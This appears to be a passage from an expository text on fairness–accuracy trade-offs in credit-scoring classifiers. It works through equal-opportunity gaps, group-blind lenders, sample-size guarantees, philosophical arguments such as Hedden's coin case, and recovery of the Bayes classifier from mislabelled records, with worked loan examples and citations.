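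If a lender knows each applicant's group, only the Bayes classifier's pair of errors is on that accuracy frontier. Ignoring ties at q = 1/2, inputs are then balanced exactly when the Bayes classifier has no opportunity gap. Otherwise, every way of closing the gap makes predictions worse for at least one group and better for none. Less accurate predictions can still benefit some members of a group. When the lender closes the gap by accepting 200 people from 0-low, group 0's error rises from 0.28 to 0.52, but 40 more of its repayers get loans.

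### Banning or blurring an input

A regulator often can't choose a lender's classifier but can decide which data the lender may use. Liang and colleagues study a regulator that cares about fairness and a lender that cares only about accuracy. The regulator may remove an input, make it coarser or add noise to it, and the lender then makes the most accurate decisions it can with the result. The regulator can bring about any feasible pair of errors that the lender finds no worse than having no information.

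The same idea works for equal opportunity. Suppose the lender in the loan example sees only a rating. The regulator gives an A to everyone in 0-high and to a random 300 of the 400 people in 1-high, and a B to everyone else. Among people with an A, 72% repay, compared with 36% of those with a B, so a lender that wants only accuracy accepts the As and refuses the Bs. The gap is then zero and the accuracy is 0.68, the highest that any classifier with equal opportunity can achieve.

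Removing an input completely is a cruder measure. Liang and colleagues prove that banning group membership leaves every designer worse off if and only if the remaining inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group's error is strictly lower under its own best classifier. In the example with changes of address, a lender that also knows the group can reach an error of 0.2 in both groups, which is better than anything it could achieve without that knowledge. When the inputs are skewed, some designers lose nothing from the ban. In the loan example, a designer who wants only the lowest average error gets 0.26 with or without group membership, but one who wants equal errors gets 0.28 in both groups with it and 0.288 without it.

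The draft also covers regulators that may use group membership. In that case, banning any other input hurts every designer, provided that the input changes the best decision for some people in the group with the higher error (or in both groups, if their errors are equal). In the draft's example, half of each group has the positive outcome, and an input such as a test score predicts the outcome perfectly in one group and is right 60% of the time in the other. The errors are 0 and 0.4 with the score, and 0.5 in both groups without it. A regulator who wants equal errors has to ban the score if they can't use group membership. If they can, they should instead add noise to the first group's scores, which gives an error of 0.4 in both groups.

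Equal opportunity leads to a different classifier in this example. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate classifier with zero gap uses the score in the first group and accepts everyone in the second. The errors are 0 and 0.5, so accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.6 when the errors must be equal. In the loan example, equal opportunity reduced accuracy more than equal errors did. The accuracy lost under one criterion is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy lost under the other.

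### Lenders that may not use group membership

Every formula for group cut-offs in the earlier sections assumes that the lender can treat two people with the same features differently because of their group. Many lenders can't, often for legal reasons. A *group-blind* classifier doesn't use group membership to make decisions, although its designers may have used group membership to train it.

Hiding group membership from a classifier can lower the best accuracy it can reach with zero gap, even when knowing the group wouldn't improve accuracy without that constraint. If the lender in the loan example sees only whether an applicant is low or high, its Bayes classifier is the same as before, with an accuracy of 0.74 and a gap of 0.222. But the high applicants include 89% of group 1's repayers and only 67% of group 0's, so accepting high applicants more often than low ones favours group 1, and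 doing the reverse favours group 0. The only classifiers with zero gap therefore ignore whether an applicant is low or high, and the best accuracy with zero gap falls from 0.68 when the lender sees group membership to 0.54 when it doesn't.

This is total conflict in a population where both groups have people on each side of one half. The previous section's test rules out total conflict there for a lender that knows the group, because such a lender can adjust each group separately. For small improvements, a blind lender also loses more accuracy per unit of gap closed, 0.9 compared with 0.27 for the lender that knows the group.

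Other features can partly stand in for group membership. Suppose the form also shows whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. In group 1, 80% of each type live in the north, and in group 0, 80% of each type live in the south. Within a group, the address is unrelated to repayment. The best accuracy with zero gap rises from 0.54 to 0.663, because the lender can now refuse five in thirteen of the high applicants from the north, most of whom are in group 1.

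But the lender also refuses some people in group 0 who live in the north. It refuses about 15 of the 40 strong group 0 applicants there and accepts all 160 in the south, so group 0's true positive rate falls from 0.667 to 0.615. The gap closes, but group 0, which had the lower rate, gets fewer loans than if the lender had ignored fairness.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) found this pattern when a blind classifier had to equalise acceptance rates. In their simulated hiring process, past decisions depended only on work experience, and men had more of it. A blind method trained to equalise hiring rates used hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with over twelve years of experience, and hired some long-haired men who lacked the experience to be hired otherwise.

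They also used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. To imitate past bias, they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The blind method still switched 43 students from admission to rejection, five of them women. At best, it admitted women at 77.6% of the rate for men. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point.

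Lipton and colleagues note that their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity. However, a lender that knows the group can still always do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can copy any blind classifier. Other methods besides the one they tested also treat people within a group unequally. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) calls a classifier envy-free within a group if the fairness correction never rejects someone the Bayes classifier would accept while accepting someone in the same group the Bayes classifier would reject. The paper shows that the best blind classifier with equal acceptance rates generally fails this test.

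For equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, express the gap of a blind classifier in terms of the probable group of each applicant. Let q(x) be the share of people with form x who repay, and s(x) the share of those repayers who are in group 1. Minimising error + λ × gap for each form then gives

cut-off at x = 1 / (2 − λ[s(x)/p₁ − (1 − s(x))/p₀]).

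If s(x) is 1 or 0, the form identifies the group of anyone who repays, and the formula is the same as the earlier one for a lender that knows the group. If s(x) is between 0 and 1, the correction is a weighted average of the two groups' corrections. In the example with addresses, λ is 0.346 and high applicants face a cut-off of 0.78 in the north and 0.36 in the south. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* finds the same structure for more than two groups, with corrections that depend on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

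The formula also shows that blindness limits the lender severely when s(x) is nearly the same for every form. The lender then cannot tell the groups apart, and moving the cut-offs changes both true positive rates together. As Lipton and colleagues point out, a blind lender thus has a reason to collect features that predict group membership and not repayment, even though blindness is meant to keep group membership out of the decision.

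### Frontiers estimated from limited data

So far we have assumed that the lender knows every q, but a real lender has only a sample. True positive rates are especially hard to estimate from a sample because only repayers count towards them. If the lender applies the best zero-gap classifier from the loan example to 1,000 new applicants, about 180 will be repayers in group 0 and 360 will be repayers in group 1. The observed gap then has a standard error of about 0.043, so it will exceed 0.08 in either direction in roughly one sample in twenty, even though the true gap is zero.

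A lender that has to guarantee a small gap therefore needs a safety margin. Hou and Zhang require the true gap to be at most some limit α with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data. Their classifiers meet this standard with samples of any size, while most earlier methods meet it only as the sample grows without bound. With the standard error above, a lender that wanted 95% confidence in a limit of 0.10 would have to aim for an observed gap of about 0.03. On the frontier, this lowers accuracy from 0.707 to about 0.688. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) describes a trade-off between fairness, accuracy and sample size, in which the accuracy loss that can be proved for a finite sample exceeds the loss on the true frontier. Hou and Zhang find that blind classifiers lose more accuracy to the guarantee because they must also predict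 the group, and that a very strict limit may leave them with no useful predictions.

Small samples can also hide the conflict. If the form is so detailed that no two applicants match, each form in the sample has a repayment rate of 0 or 1. The data then look deterministic, and a classifier that memorised them would have perfect accuracy and no gap on the sample, but neither result would hold for new applicants. More features enlarge the true feasible region but may make it harder to find a good classifier within it.

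Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how estimation moves a lender away from its chosen point. They use a single linear regression model for two groups and measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors. Their central finding is that estimation affects the two groups' errors unequally, and one group's error may even fall while the other's rises.

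Suppose a model uses one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the best slope is 1 for group 0 and 3 for group 1. If the designer weights the groups equally, the best shared slope is 2, which adds 1 to each group's squared error. If the designer knows both slopes but estimates the variances as 1.2 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, the shared slope becomes (1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3)/2 = 1.8. The added error then falls to 0.64 in group 0 and rises to 1.44 in group 1. The average added error rises by only 4%, so a designer who tracked the average would hardly notice the change.

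Fallah and colleagues call this part of the error "bias". It grows with the distance between the groups' best models, and disappears if the designer already knows how the features vary in each group. The other part, "variance", comes from uncertainty about the slopes themselves. Reducing each part requires a different sample. If the groups are similar, the designer should collect more data on the group that has more weight in the objective and more variable features. If the groups are very different and the designer must also estimate how the features vary, it should collect similar amounts on both. These results concern squared error rather than true positive rates, though the same two parts appear in an extension to logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

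They also bound the distance between the estimated and true frontiers at all points at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides methods for estimating the frontier of Liang and colleagues and measuring the estimate's uncertainty in large samples.

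## Should fairness be judged by what happened or by what was likely?

Equal opportunity conflicts with accuracy because it compares people who turned out to repay. When the lender decides, it can't know who will repay, only each applicant's probability of repaying, q. If we judge fairness by q instead, the conflict disappears.

One criterion of this sort requires the lender to treat people with the same q alike, whatever their group. Another requires it to accept everyone with q above one half in both groups. The Bayes classifier meets both on every data source, as long as it treats everyone with q equal to one half alike. Neither criterion lowers accuracy, so total conflict can't occur under either.

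In the loan example, the Bayes classifier applies one cut-off to everyone but still has an opportunity gap of 0.222. One third of group 0's repayers have a q below the cut-off, compared with one ninth of group 1's, and the gap is the difference between these shares. With a single cut-off, the gap depends only on how q is distributed within each group.

### People at the margin

This is the problem of infra-marginality. An applicant is marginal if q is close to the cut-off and infra-marginal if q is well inside it. A true positive rate averages over both, so it can differ between groups even if the lender treats marginal applicants identically. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* traces the point to Ayres (2002), whose work Corbett-Davies and Goel later applied to algorithms. They hold that the least promising applicant the lender accepts should be equally promising in each group.

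The earlier example with smoothly spread success probabilities meets this test. The last applicant accepted has q = 0.5 in both groups, although the true positive rates are 0.75 and 0.875. Closing the gap at the lowest cost moves the cut-offs to 0.43 and 0.57, and the lender then refuses people in group 1 who are more likely to repay than some it accepts in group 0. (In the loan example, the weakest accepted applicants have q = 0.6 and q = 0.8, but only because nobody has a q between those values and the cut-off.)

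The best classifier with zero gap in the loan example has the same feature. It refuses 100 people with q = 0.8 while accepting all 200 with q = 0.6. This doesn't break the rule about people with the same q, since no value of q occurs in both groups. It breaks a slightly stronger rule, that nobody should have a lower chance of a loan than someone less likely to repay. Writing h(0.2) for the acceptance probability of the applicants with q = 0.2, and so on, we can arrange the gap as

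gap = [h(0.4) − h(0.2) + 8(h(0.8) − h(0.6)) + 2(h(0.6) − h(0.2))] / 9.

Under the stronger rule, none of the three differences can be negative. The gap is therefore zero only if all three are zero, which means everyone has the same chance of a loan. To satisfy both the stronger rule and equal opportunity, a lender has to ignore the forms, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.54.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023) that enforcing criteria such as equal error rates can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In one example, a college wants a diverse and well-prepared class. They prove that enforcing any of several popular criteria almost always produces an admissions policy that is worse on both counts than some other policy open to the college. They conclude that designers should compare the consequences of policies directly. The loan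 example gives this some support, since the cheapest way to close the gap takes loans away from group 1 and gives none to group 0.

### The argument from coins

An unwelcome consequence doesn't show that a criterion is wrong about fairness, because being fair may require accepting that consequence. Hedden gives a more direct argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describing a procedure that seems perfectly fair and showing that it violates equal opportunity.

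Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm must predict whose coin will land heads, and it predicts heads if the number on the label is above one half. It ignores the room and uses the only relevant fact, and no other method is as accurate on average.

| Room | People | Chance of heads on the label | Coins that land heads | Prediction |
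|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | 9 | heads |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | 1 | tails |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | heads |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | tails |

Ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm correctly predicts nine of the ten in room A and six of the ten in room B, an opportunity gap of 0.3. If this procedure is fair, then fairness does not require equal opportunity. It also violates nine other statistical criteria, including equal false positive rates and equal overall error rates. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires that, among the people in each group who are given a certain score, the share with the positive outcome equals that score.

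To close the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy, the algorithm would have to predict heads for three quarters of the people whose coins are labelled 0.4. Someone might object that no prediction about a coin can be unfair, because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes to the predictions, and nobody would be treated worse because of their room even then.

Because people are assigned to rooms at random, two rooms of 20 can easily end up with different mixtures of coins, but two rooms of 20,000 would have nearly identical mixtures and a gap close to zero. A large gap between large groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike rooms, influence people's features and have been the basis of oppression, but he correctly points out that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to prove the criterion isn't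 necessary for fairness. This leaves open whether a gap is unfair when group membership has shaped people's chances.

### A complaint about grades

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about equal false positive rates. Long calls the bad outcome positive, so in the loan example a false positive is a repayer who is refused. Long's false positive rate is therefore one minus the true positive rate that equal opportunity equalises, and Long's argument is also an argument against equal opportunity.

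Long imagines a fallible teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 wrongly get a B (10%), as do 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that being in section 2 made a wrong grade four times as likely.

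Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that section 2 was treated unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how someone is treated relative to others, from non-comparative ones. On Long's account, the false positive rate isn't any individual's risk of error, so a difference in rates doesn't support a comparative complaint.

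Whether this is right depends on why the rates differ. If the teacher ignored the section and deserving papers looked equally good in both, the teacher would misgrade them at the same rate. Rates of 10% and 40% can arise only if deserving papers in section 2 look weaker or the teacher marks section 2 more harshly. In the first case, Filbert's paper would probably have got a B in either section. In the second, it might have got an A in section 1, and Filbert has a good comparative complaint. The 80% figure doesn't rule this out, because Long's numbers also imply that 90% of the As in section 1 are correct but only 60% of those in section 2.

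Every cut-off reflects a judgement about how bad false positives and false negatives are. Long argues that if these mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, a fair procedure uses the same cut-off for both. If detention before trial does more harm to black defendants and their communities, a different cut-off for them may be justified. A difference in error rates adds nothing to that justification, which comes from the harm. Long illustrates this with an imagined court that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cut-off for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

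Long overstates one step of the argument by saying that a single cut-off on calibrated scores always gives a higher false positive rate to the group with more bad outcomes. In an earlier example, with q = 0.8 and 0.4 in one group and 0.6 and 0.3 in the other, the default rates are 0.4 and 0.55, yet a lender using a cut-off of one half refuses one third of the repayers in both groups. The argument about harm doesn't depend on this step.

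### Where the probabilities come from

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply to Hedden on a difference between coins and loan applicants. A coin's label describes that coin, and we could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. When a lender gives an applicant q = 0.8, the number means that 80% of other people with similar forms repaid. We can't check it the same way for that applicant, because nobody can take out the same loan a thousand times.

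Viganò and colleagues begin with the principle that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which stronger reasons can override. An insurer respects this principle if it sets a driver's premium using only the driver's own record, but if it uses the accidents of other people of the same age and gender, it treats the driver as an example of a type and must justify doing so. The benefits may justify it, for instance if using other people's data raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60% to 80%. But they suggest that benefits alone may not be enough, and that the harm from mistakes must also be proportionate across groups. Satisfying equalized odds, or another statistical criterion, might make it proportionate. The coin case can't rule this out, because it involves no data about other people.

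They don't claim to have shown that any particular criterion is necessary, only that the coin case doesn't settle the question for most real predictions. Even this is doubtful, because Hedden has a second version of the case without coins. In it, a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults from people's features, and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. This algorithm relies on data about other people, but a difference in true positive rates between the rooms still doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. If statistical criteria are necessary for fairness between races or sexes, the reason must have something to do with those groups, not just the source of the data.

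The principle also gives uncertain support to equal opportunity. A lender that closes the gap still uses the same values of q, and usually group membership too. The 100 people in 1-high whom it refuses could say that it treated them even less as individuals.

### Probabilities depend on the form

A stronger reply starts from the fact that q depends on the form, so two people with equal q on one form may have very different values of q on another.

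Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, develops this into an objection to calibration. People often defend calibration by saying that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups. In one example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and two sexes. The score is calibrated by race and by age, since 80% of the people with that score in each racial and age group have the predicted outcome. But the figure is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for young white women. If Emily is a young white woman with a score of 8, her probability could be 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group we place her in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, so calibration within a few chosen groups can't guarantee that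 equal scores mean the same thing for individuals.

Hu also criticises the use of stylised cases. People in the coin example have only a coin and a room, so the question of which group to use never comes up. Nor does it come up in the loan example, where applicants have no features beyond their type. Hu extends the objection to every attempt to derive fairness towards individuals from group statistics, which would include equal opportunity.

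*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either, at least when it fails because base rates differ. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Spanning keeps some of calibration's properties and, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

The dependence on the form matters most when a lender measures one group poorly. As the previous section showed, if the lender can't tell low from high in group 0, the Bayes classifier refuses the whole group. It treats people with equal q alike, so it is fair when judged by q. But 200 of the people it refuses would have had q = 0.6 on the fuller form, and 120 of them would have repaid. The lender treats them like applicants who are less likely to repay only because it didn't ask the questions that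 would have distinguished them.

Defenders of equalized odds can use this to answer the coin argument. They can define qualified people as those who really are a good risk at the time of the decision, whatever the lender knows, and require equal treatment of them. In the coin case, the qualified are the people whose coins favour heads. The algorithm predicts heads for all of them in both rooms, so it satisfies the revised criterion. Outside such examples, qualified people in a disadvantaged group may often have records that make them look unqualified, because disadvantage itself affects those records, for example through irregular work. A lender that relies on the records refuses more of the qualified people in that group, even if it reads every form the same way.

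The table below compares the standards for the Bayes classifier, counting applicants as qualified if their q on the full form is above one half.

| | Full form | Form that can't tell low from high in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats equal q on its own form alike | yes | yes |
| Gap in acceptance among the qualified | 0 | 1 |
| Gap in acceptance among repayers | 0.222 | 0.889 |

Judging fairness by the lender's own q gives the same verdict on the full form and the poorer form, although the poorer form is much worse for group 0. The gap among repayers rises sharply with the poorer form, which is an advantage of using realised outcomes. But the gap isn't zero even with the full form, where all the qualified applicants get loans.

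The gap among the qualified has neither problem, but a lender with the poorer form can't calculate it. The full form isn't definitive either, since a longer one might divide 0-high into people with q = 0.9 and people with q = 0.3. If the form became detailed enough to determine every outcome, the qualified and the repayers would be the same people. Realised outcomes therefore give a lender something it can observe later without deciding which form is right, but they also include any luck that came after the decision.

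### Does repaying a loan show that someone deserved it?

So far, the case for realised outcomes has been that they reveal what the lender failed to measure. They might also matter in their own right, if they show what a person has earned. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) sets out this view using economic models of equality of opportunity. In these models, people who are alike in everything they can be held accountable for should have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

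Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what the person gets minus what the person deserves. Their fairness condition requires advantage to have the same distribution in each group among equally deserving people. Suppose an accepted applicant gets 1, a refused one gets 0, and what a person deserves is Y. A repayer deserves 1, and so has an advantage of 0 if accepted and −1 if refused. The distribution of advantage among repayers is the same in both groups exactly when the true positive rates are equal. Applying the same condition to defaulters gives equal false positive rates, and the two equalities together are equalized odds.

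The derivation assumes that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail because outcomes may reflect past injustice. It can also fail because of luck. Suppose two groups of equally careful people default only if they lose their jobs. Everyone in group 1 works in a safe industry and has q = 0.9. Half of group 0 does too, while the other half works in an industry with frequent layoffs and has q = 0.4. If care is what makes people deserving, they all deserve a loan equally.

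Suppose the lender accepts everyone in group 0 from the safe industry and half of those from the unsafe one. It accepts 75% of the group's members but about 85% of its repayers, because people in the unsafe industry are less likely to repay. It can satisfy equal opportunity by accepting 85% of group 1. Equally careful people then have a 75% chance of a loan in group 0 and an 85% chance in group 1. Under the framework of Heidari and colleagues, if everyone is equally deserving, fairness requires equal acceptance rates (demographic parity). Equal opportunity differs because it counts only the careful people who also kept their jobs.

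Heidari and colleagues themselves describe a case where outcomes seem the wrong basis for deciding what people deserve. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, even if they cause no accident, because whether they cause one is mostly luck. In Heidari and colleagues' framework, treating predicted risk as what a person deserves leads to a different criterion, predictive value parity, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share in each group have the positive outcome.

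Philosophers disagree about how much luck a fair system should remove. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, explain that luck egalitarians accept the effects of people's choices but not those of brute luck, such as having rich parents or being struck by lightning. John Rawls's principle is mainly about giving equally talented and motivated children the same chances to develop, and it is too late for that by the time an algorithm makes its decision. Arif Khan and colleagues also object to deriving fairness measures by mathematical proof, as Heidari and colleagues do, because doing so hides the moral choices from the people who have to make them.

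The desert reading is also hard to apply to lending, because someone can't have earned a loan by repaying it. Repayment comes later, and only if the lender approves the loan. The reading fits better when the outcome already exists but is hidden, as with a paper that deserves an A.

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that measures based on equality of opportunity apply only when a resource should go to the deserving, not when it should go to people in need or when everyone should end up with the same amount. This may be too narrow. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* includes the example of diabetes screening, where Y records whether a patient already has the disease. Patients with diabetes haven't earned a test, but they have a claim to one that doesn't depend on what their doctors know. If doctors miss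 40% of them in one group and 10% in another, the first group has a serious complaint. So the case for judging by realised outcomes seems strongest when the outcome is already a fact at the time of the decision and gives the person a claim, whether from desert or from need. It is weaker for loans, where much of the outcome is not yet determined.

### Unfairness, evidence and the cost of uncertainty

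The debate often treats three separate questions as one: whether a gap is unfair in itself, whether it is evidence of unfairness, and who should bear the consequences of the lender's uncertainty. The coin case shows only that a gap is not always unfair in itself, so it doesn't follow that lenders can ignore gaps.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, proposes treating all statistical criteria as evidence. On this view, meeting a criterion can be a sign of fairness and violating it a sign of unfairness, but how much either one matters depends on the task and on what else we know. Hedden also allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, for example a sign that an algorithm relies on group membership.

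In the loan example, a single cut-off of one half already produces a gap of 0.222, so an auditor who knows the distribution of q learns nothing from finding that gap. If the records showed a gap of 0.4, the auditor would have to explain the other 0.178. Perhaps loan officers had turned down about 53 of the 200 people in 0-high, against the lender's own rule. A gap of zero can also be a warning, because officers who disliked group 1 and refused 100 of the 400 people in 1-high would close the gap completely. Comparing the observed gap with the gap a single cut-off would produce exposes both problems, but it can't show whether the form itself measures one group badly.

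Even if the lender has done nothing wrong, its uncertainty about who will repay harms some people. Repayers whom it refuses miss out on a loan, and the lender loses money on defaulters whom it accepts. The next table shows who is affected per 1,000 applicants.

| | Repayers refused in group 0 | Repayers refused in group 1 | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 60 | 40 | 160 |
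| Gap closed by lowering group 1's rate | 60 | 120 | 140 |
| Gap closed by raising group 0's rate | 20 | 40 | 320 |

Under the Bayes classifier, group 0 makes up one third of the repayers but 60% of the repayers the lender refuses. Someone could reasonably think this unjust without accusing the lender of treating anyone unfairly. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) similarly distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the justice of a distribution.

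Equal opportunity is a rather blunt answer to the distributive problem. Both ways of closing the gap satisfy it equally well, because each divides the refusals between the groups in proportion to their repayers, but the first refuses 180 repayers in total and the second 60. Equal opportunity also doesn't account for how much a refusal hurts. If people in group 0 had no other lender, refusing one of their repayers might be five times as bad as accepting a defaulter. The cut-off for group 0 would then fall to one sixth, and the lender would accept everyone in that group. The gap would be −0.111, now in favour of group 0, and on Long's account there would be no reason to close it.

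The lender need not pay, either. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions. Similarly, a government that wanted more lending to group 0 could guarantee the loans to 0-low. Taxpayers would then cover the defaults, and the lender would have no reason to refuse the loans.

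## What if the recorded outcomes are wrong or missing?

A lender can look up realised outcomes once its loans fall due, but the record may differ from what happened. A clerk may enter a repaid loan as a default, or a bank may write off late payers sooner in one neighbourhood than in another. In criminal justice, the record usually shows arrests, and many offenders are never arrested. Other outcomes are missing altogether, such as whether refused applicants would have repaid.

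### Repayers listed as defaulters

Suppose the records list some of group 1's repayers as defaulters, and every repayer in the group is equally likely to suffer this error. The repayers still on record are then a random sample of all the group's repayers. A classifier accepts the same share of a random sample as of the whole, so its measured true positive rate is correct. If the records mislabel a share ν of the repayers, the recorded success probability is (1 − ν)q, and the factor 1 − ν cancels:

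measured TPR = E[h × (1 − ν)q] / E[(1 − ν)q] = E[h × q] / E[q].

Recording errors do not cancel out of the formula for accuracy. Suppose two groups are the same size, and each has half its members at q = 0.8 and half at q = 0.2. The Bayes classifier accepts the half with q = 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.80 in both groups. If the records wrongly list 40% of group 1's repayers as defaulters, the group's recorded probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.12. Because both are below one half, the classifier that is most accurate on the records refuses everyone in group 1.

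| Classifier | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.8 |
| Most accurate on the records with zero gap | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0 |

With the gap held at zero, a lender that refused everyone in group 1 would also have to refuse everyone in group 0, where the records are right. Its recorded accuracy would drop to 0.60. Accepting the stronger half of each group gives higher recorded accuracy, and it is also the Bayes classifier for the true outcomes. A lender that checked only its records would conclude that equal opportunity had lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, when its true accuracy had risen by fifteen. Trade-offs measured on benchmark data can be misleading in the same way.

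However, the lender can't tell from the records that this has happened, because they would look the same if group 1 really had success probabilities of 0.48 and 0.12. In that case, the accuracies in the table's second column would be the true ones, and equal opportunity really would lower accuracy by a point. To tell the two cases apart, the lender needs outside evidence, for example from rechecking a sample of group 1's defaults.

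### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the Bayes classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η, so each person's q is either η or 1 − η. The groups therefore have equal base rates, and the Bayes classifier has no gap.

One group, with a share r of the population, has damaged records. Each of its repayers stays in the data with probability b₁ and each of its defaulters with probability b₀. The records then list a share ν of the remaining repayers as defaulters. All of this happens at random given the true outcome. The most accurate classifier with zero gap on the records is the true Bayes classifier if

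(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₁(1 − 2ν) − ηb₀] > 0, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₀ − ηb₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality covers the people the Bayes classifier accepts. It adds the surplus of recorded repayers over recorded defaulters in the intact group to the same surplus in the damaged group. If the total is negative, refusing everyone looks better on the records. The second inequality makes the reverse comparison for the people the classifier refuses. If it fails, accepting everyone looks better on the records. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

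In the example above, the second condition always holds and the first reduces to 0.6 − 0.8ν > 0, so recovery works as long as ν is below 75%. Without the constraint, the lender makes wrong decisions once ν passes 37.5%, because 0.8(1 − ν) is then below one half. Equal opportunity therefore corrects the lender's decisions when ν is between 37.5% and 75%. Above 75%, the constraint leads the lender to refuse everyone, which lowers its true accuracy from 0.65 to 0.50.

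Recovery is easier when the damaged group is small. Blum and Stangl show that if the group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, recovery works for any ν below 1. In principle, the records could list 99% of the group's repayers as defaulters. But the theorem assumes unlimited data. Among 1,000 applicants, such a group might have 125 repayers, and only one or two of them would be recorded as repayers, which is too few to estimate a true positive rate.

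### Other ways to correct the records

Equalized odds doesn't recover the Bayes classifier from mislabelled data, because it also requires equal false positive rates. In the example, the Bayes classifier accepts 20% of the actual defaulters in each group. But it accepts 37% of the people recorded as defaulters in group 1, because many of them actually repaid, so it violates equalized odds on the recorded data.

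Demographic parity works as well as equal opportunity in this example, because mislabelling doesn't change how many people the lender accepts, although Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity has problems here too. When nobody is missing from the data, the conditions that Sharma and Deshpande derive for demographic parity reduce to those for equal opportunity. Demographic parity can fail when people are missing. Suppose every outcome is certain, half of each group repays, and half of one group's repayers are absent from the data. A perfect classifier then accepts a third of that group's recorded members and half of the other group's, which violates demographic parity.

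A more direct correction is to give group 1's recorded repayers extra weight until they make up the same share of their group as group 0's do. In the example, each counts 2.33 times, and the lender again accepts the stronger half. This works even when ν is above 75%, where equal opportunity fails. But it can fail when the damage to the data leaves the overall share unchanged. In a case equivalent to one Blum and Stangl describe, a group has 60 repayers and 180 defaulters, and a perfect classifier could separate them. Two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the data, and half of the repayers are recorded as defaulters. That leaves 30 recorded repayers among 120 people, still a quarter, so the weights don't change. Refusing the whole group now looks exactly as accurate as using the perfect classifier, whereas equal opportunity still recovers the right answer.

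### When recovery fails

The theorem applies only if the true Bayes classifier has no gap. The population that Blum and Stangl start from is ideal in the sense used earlier, as Sharma and colleagues point out in their paper on steering, but the population in the loan example is not. Suppose the loan records list 40% of group 0's repayers as defaulters, so that the recorded probabilities are 0.12 for 0-low and 0.36 for 0-high. A lender that maximises recorded accuracy refuses all of group 0, and its true accuracy is 0.70. If the lender must also hold the gap at zero, it chooses the best classifier that truly has zero gap, whose true accuracy is 0.68. Neither approach recovers the Bayes classifier, whose accuracy is 0.74, and here the constraint lowers true accuracy.

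Sharma and Deshpande tried to relax the other assumptions. They show that in the damaged group

recorded probability = (1 − ν)q / (q + (b₀/b₁)(1 − q)),

which rises with q. The damage therefore leaves the ranking of applicants within the group intact, and a cut-off on the recorded probability is equivalent to some cut-off on q. This lets them drop the requirement that every q equals η or 1 − η. It is enough that no q lies between the two, provided that the groups have equal base rates and the Bayes classifier accepts equal shares of them.

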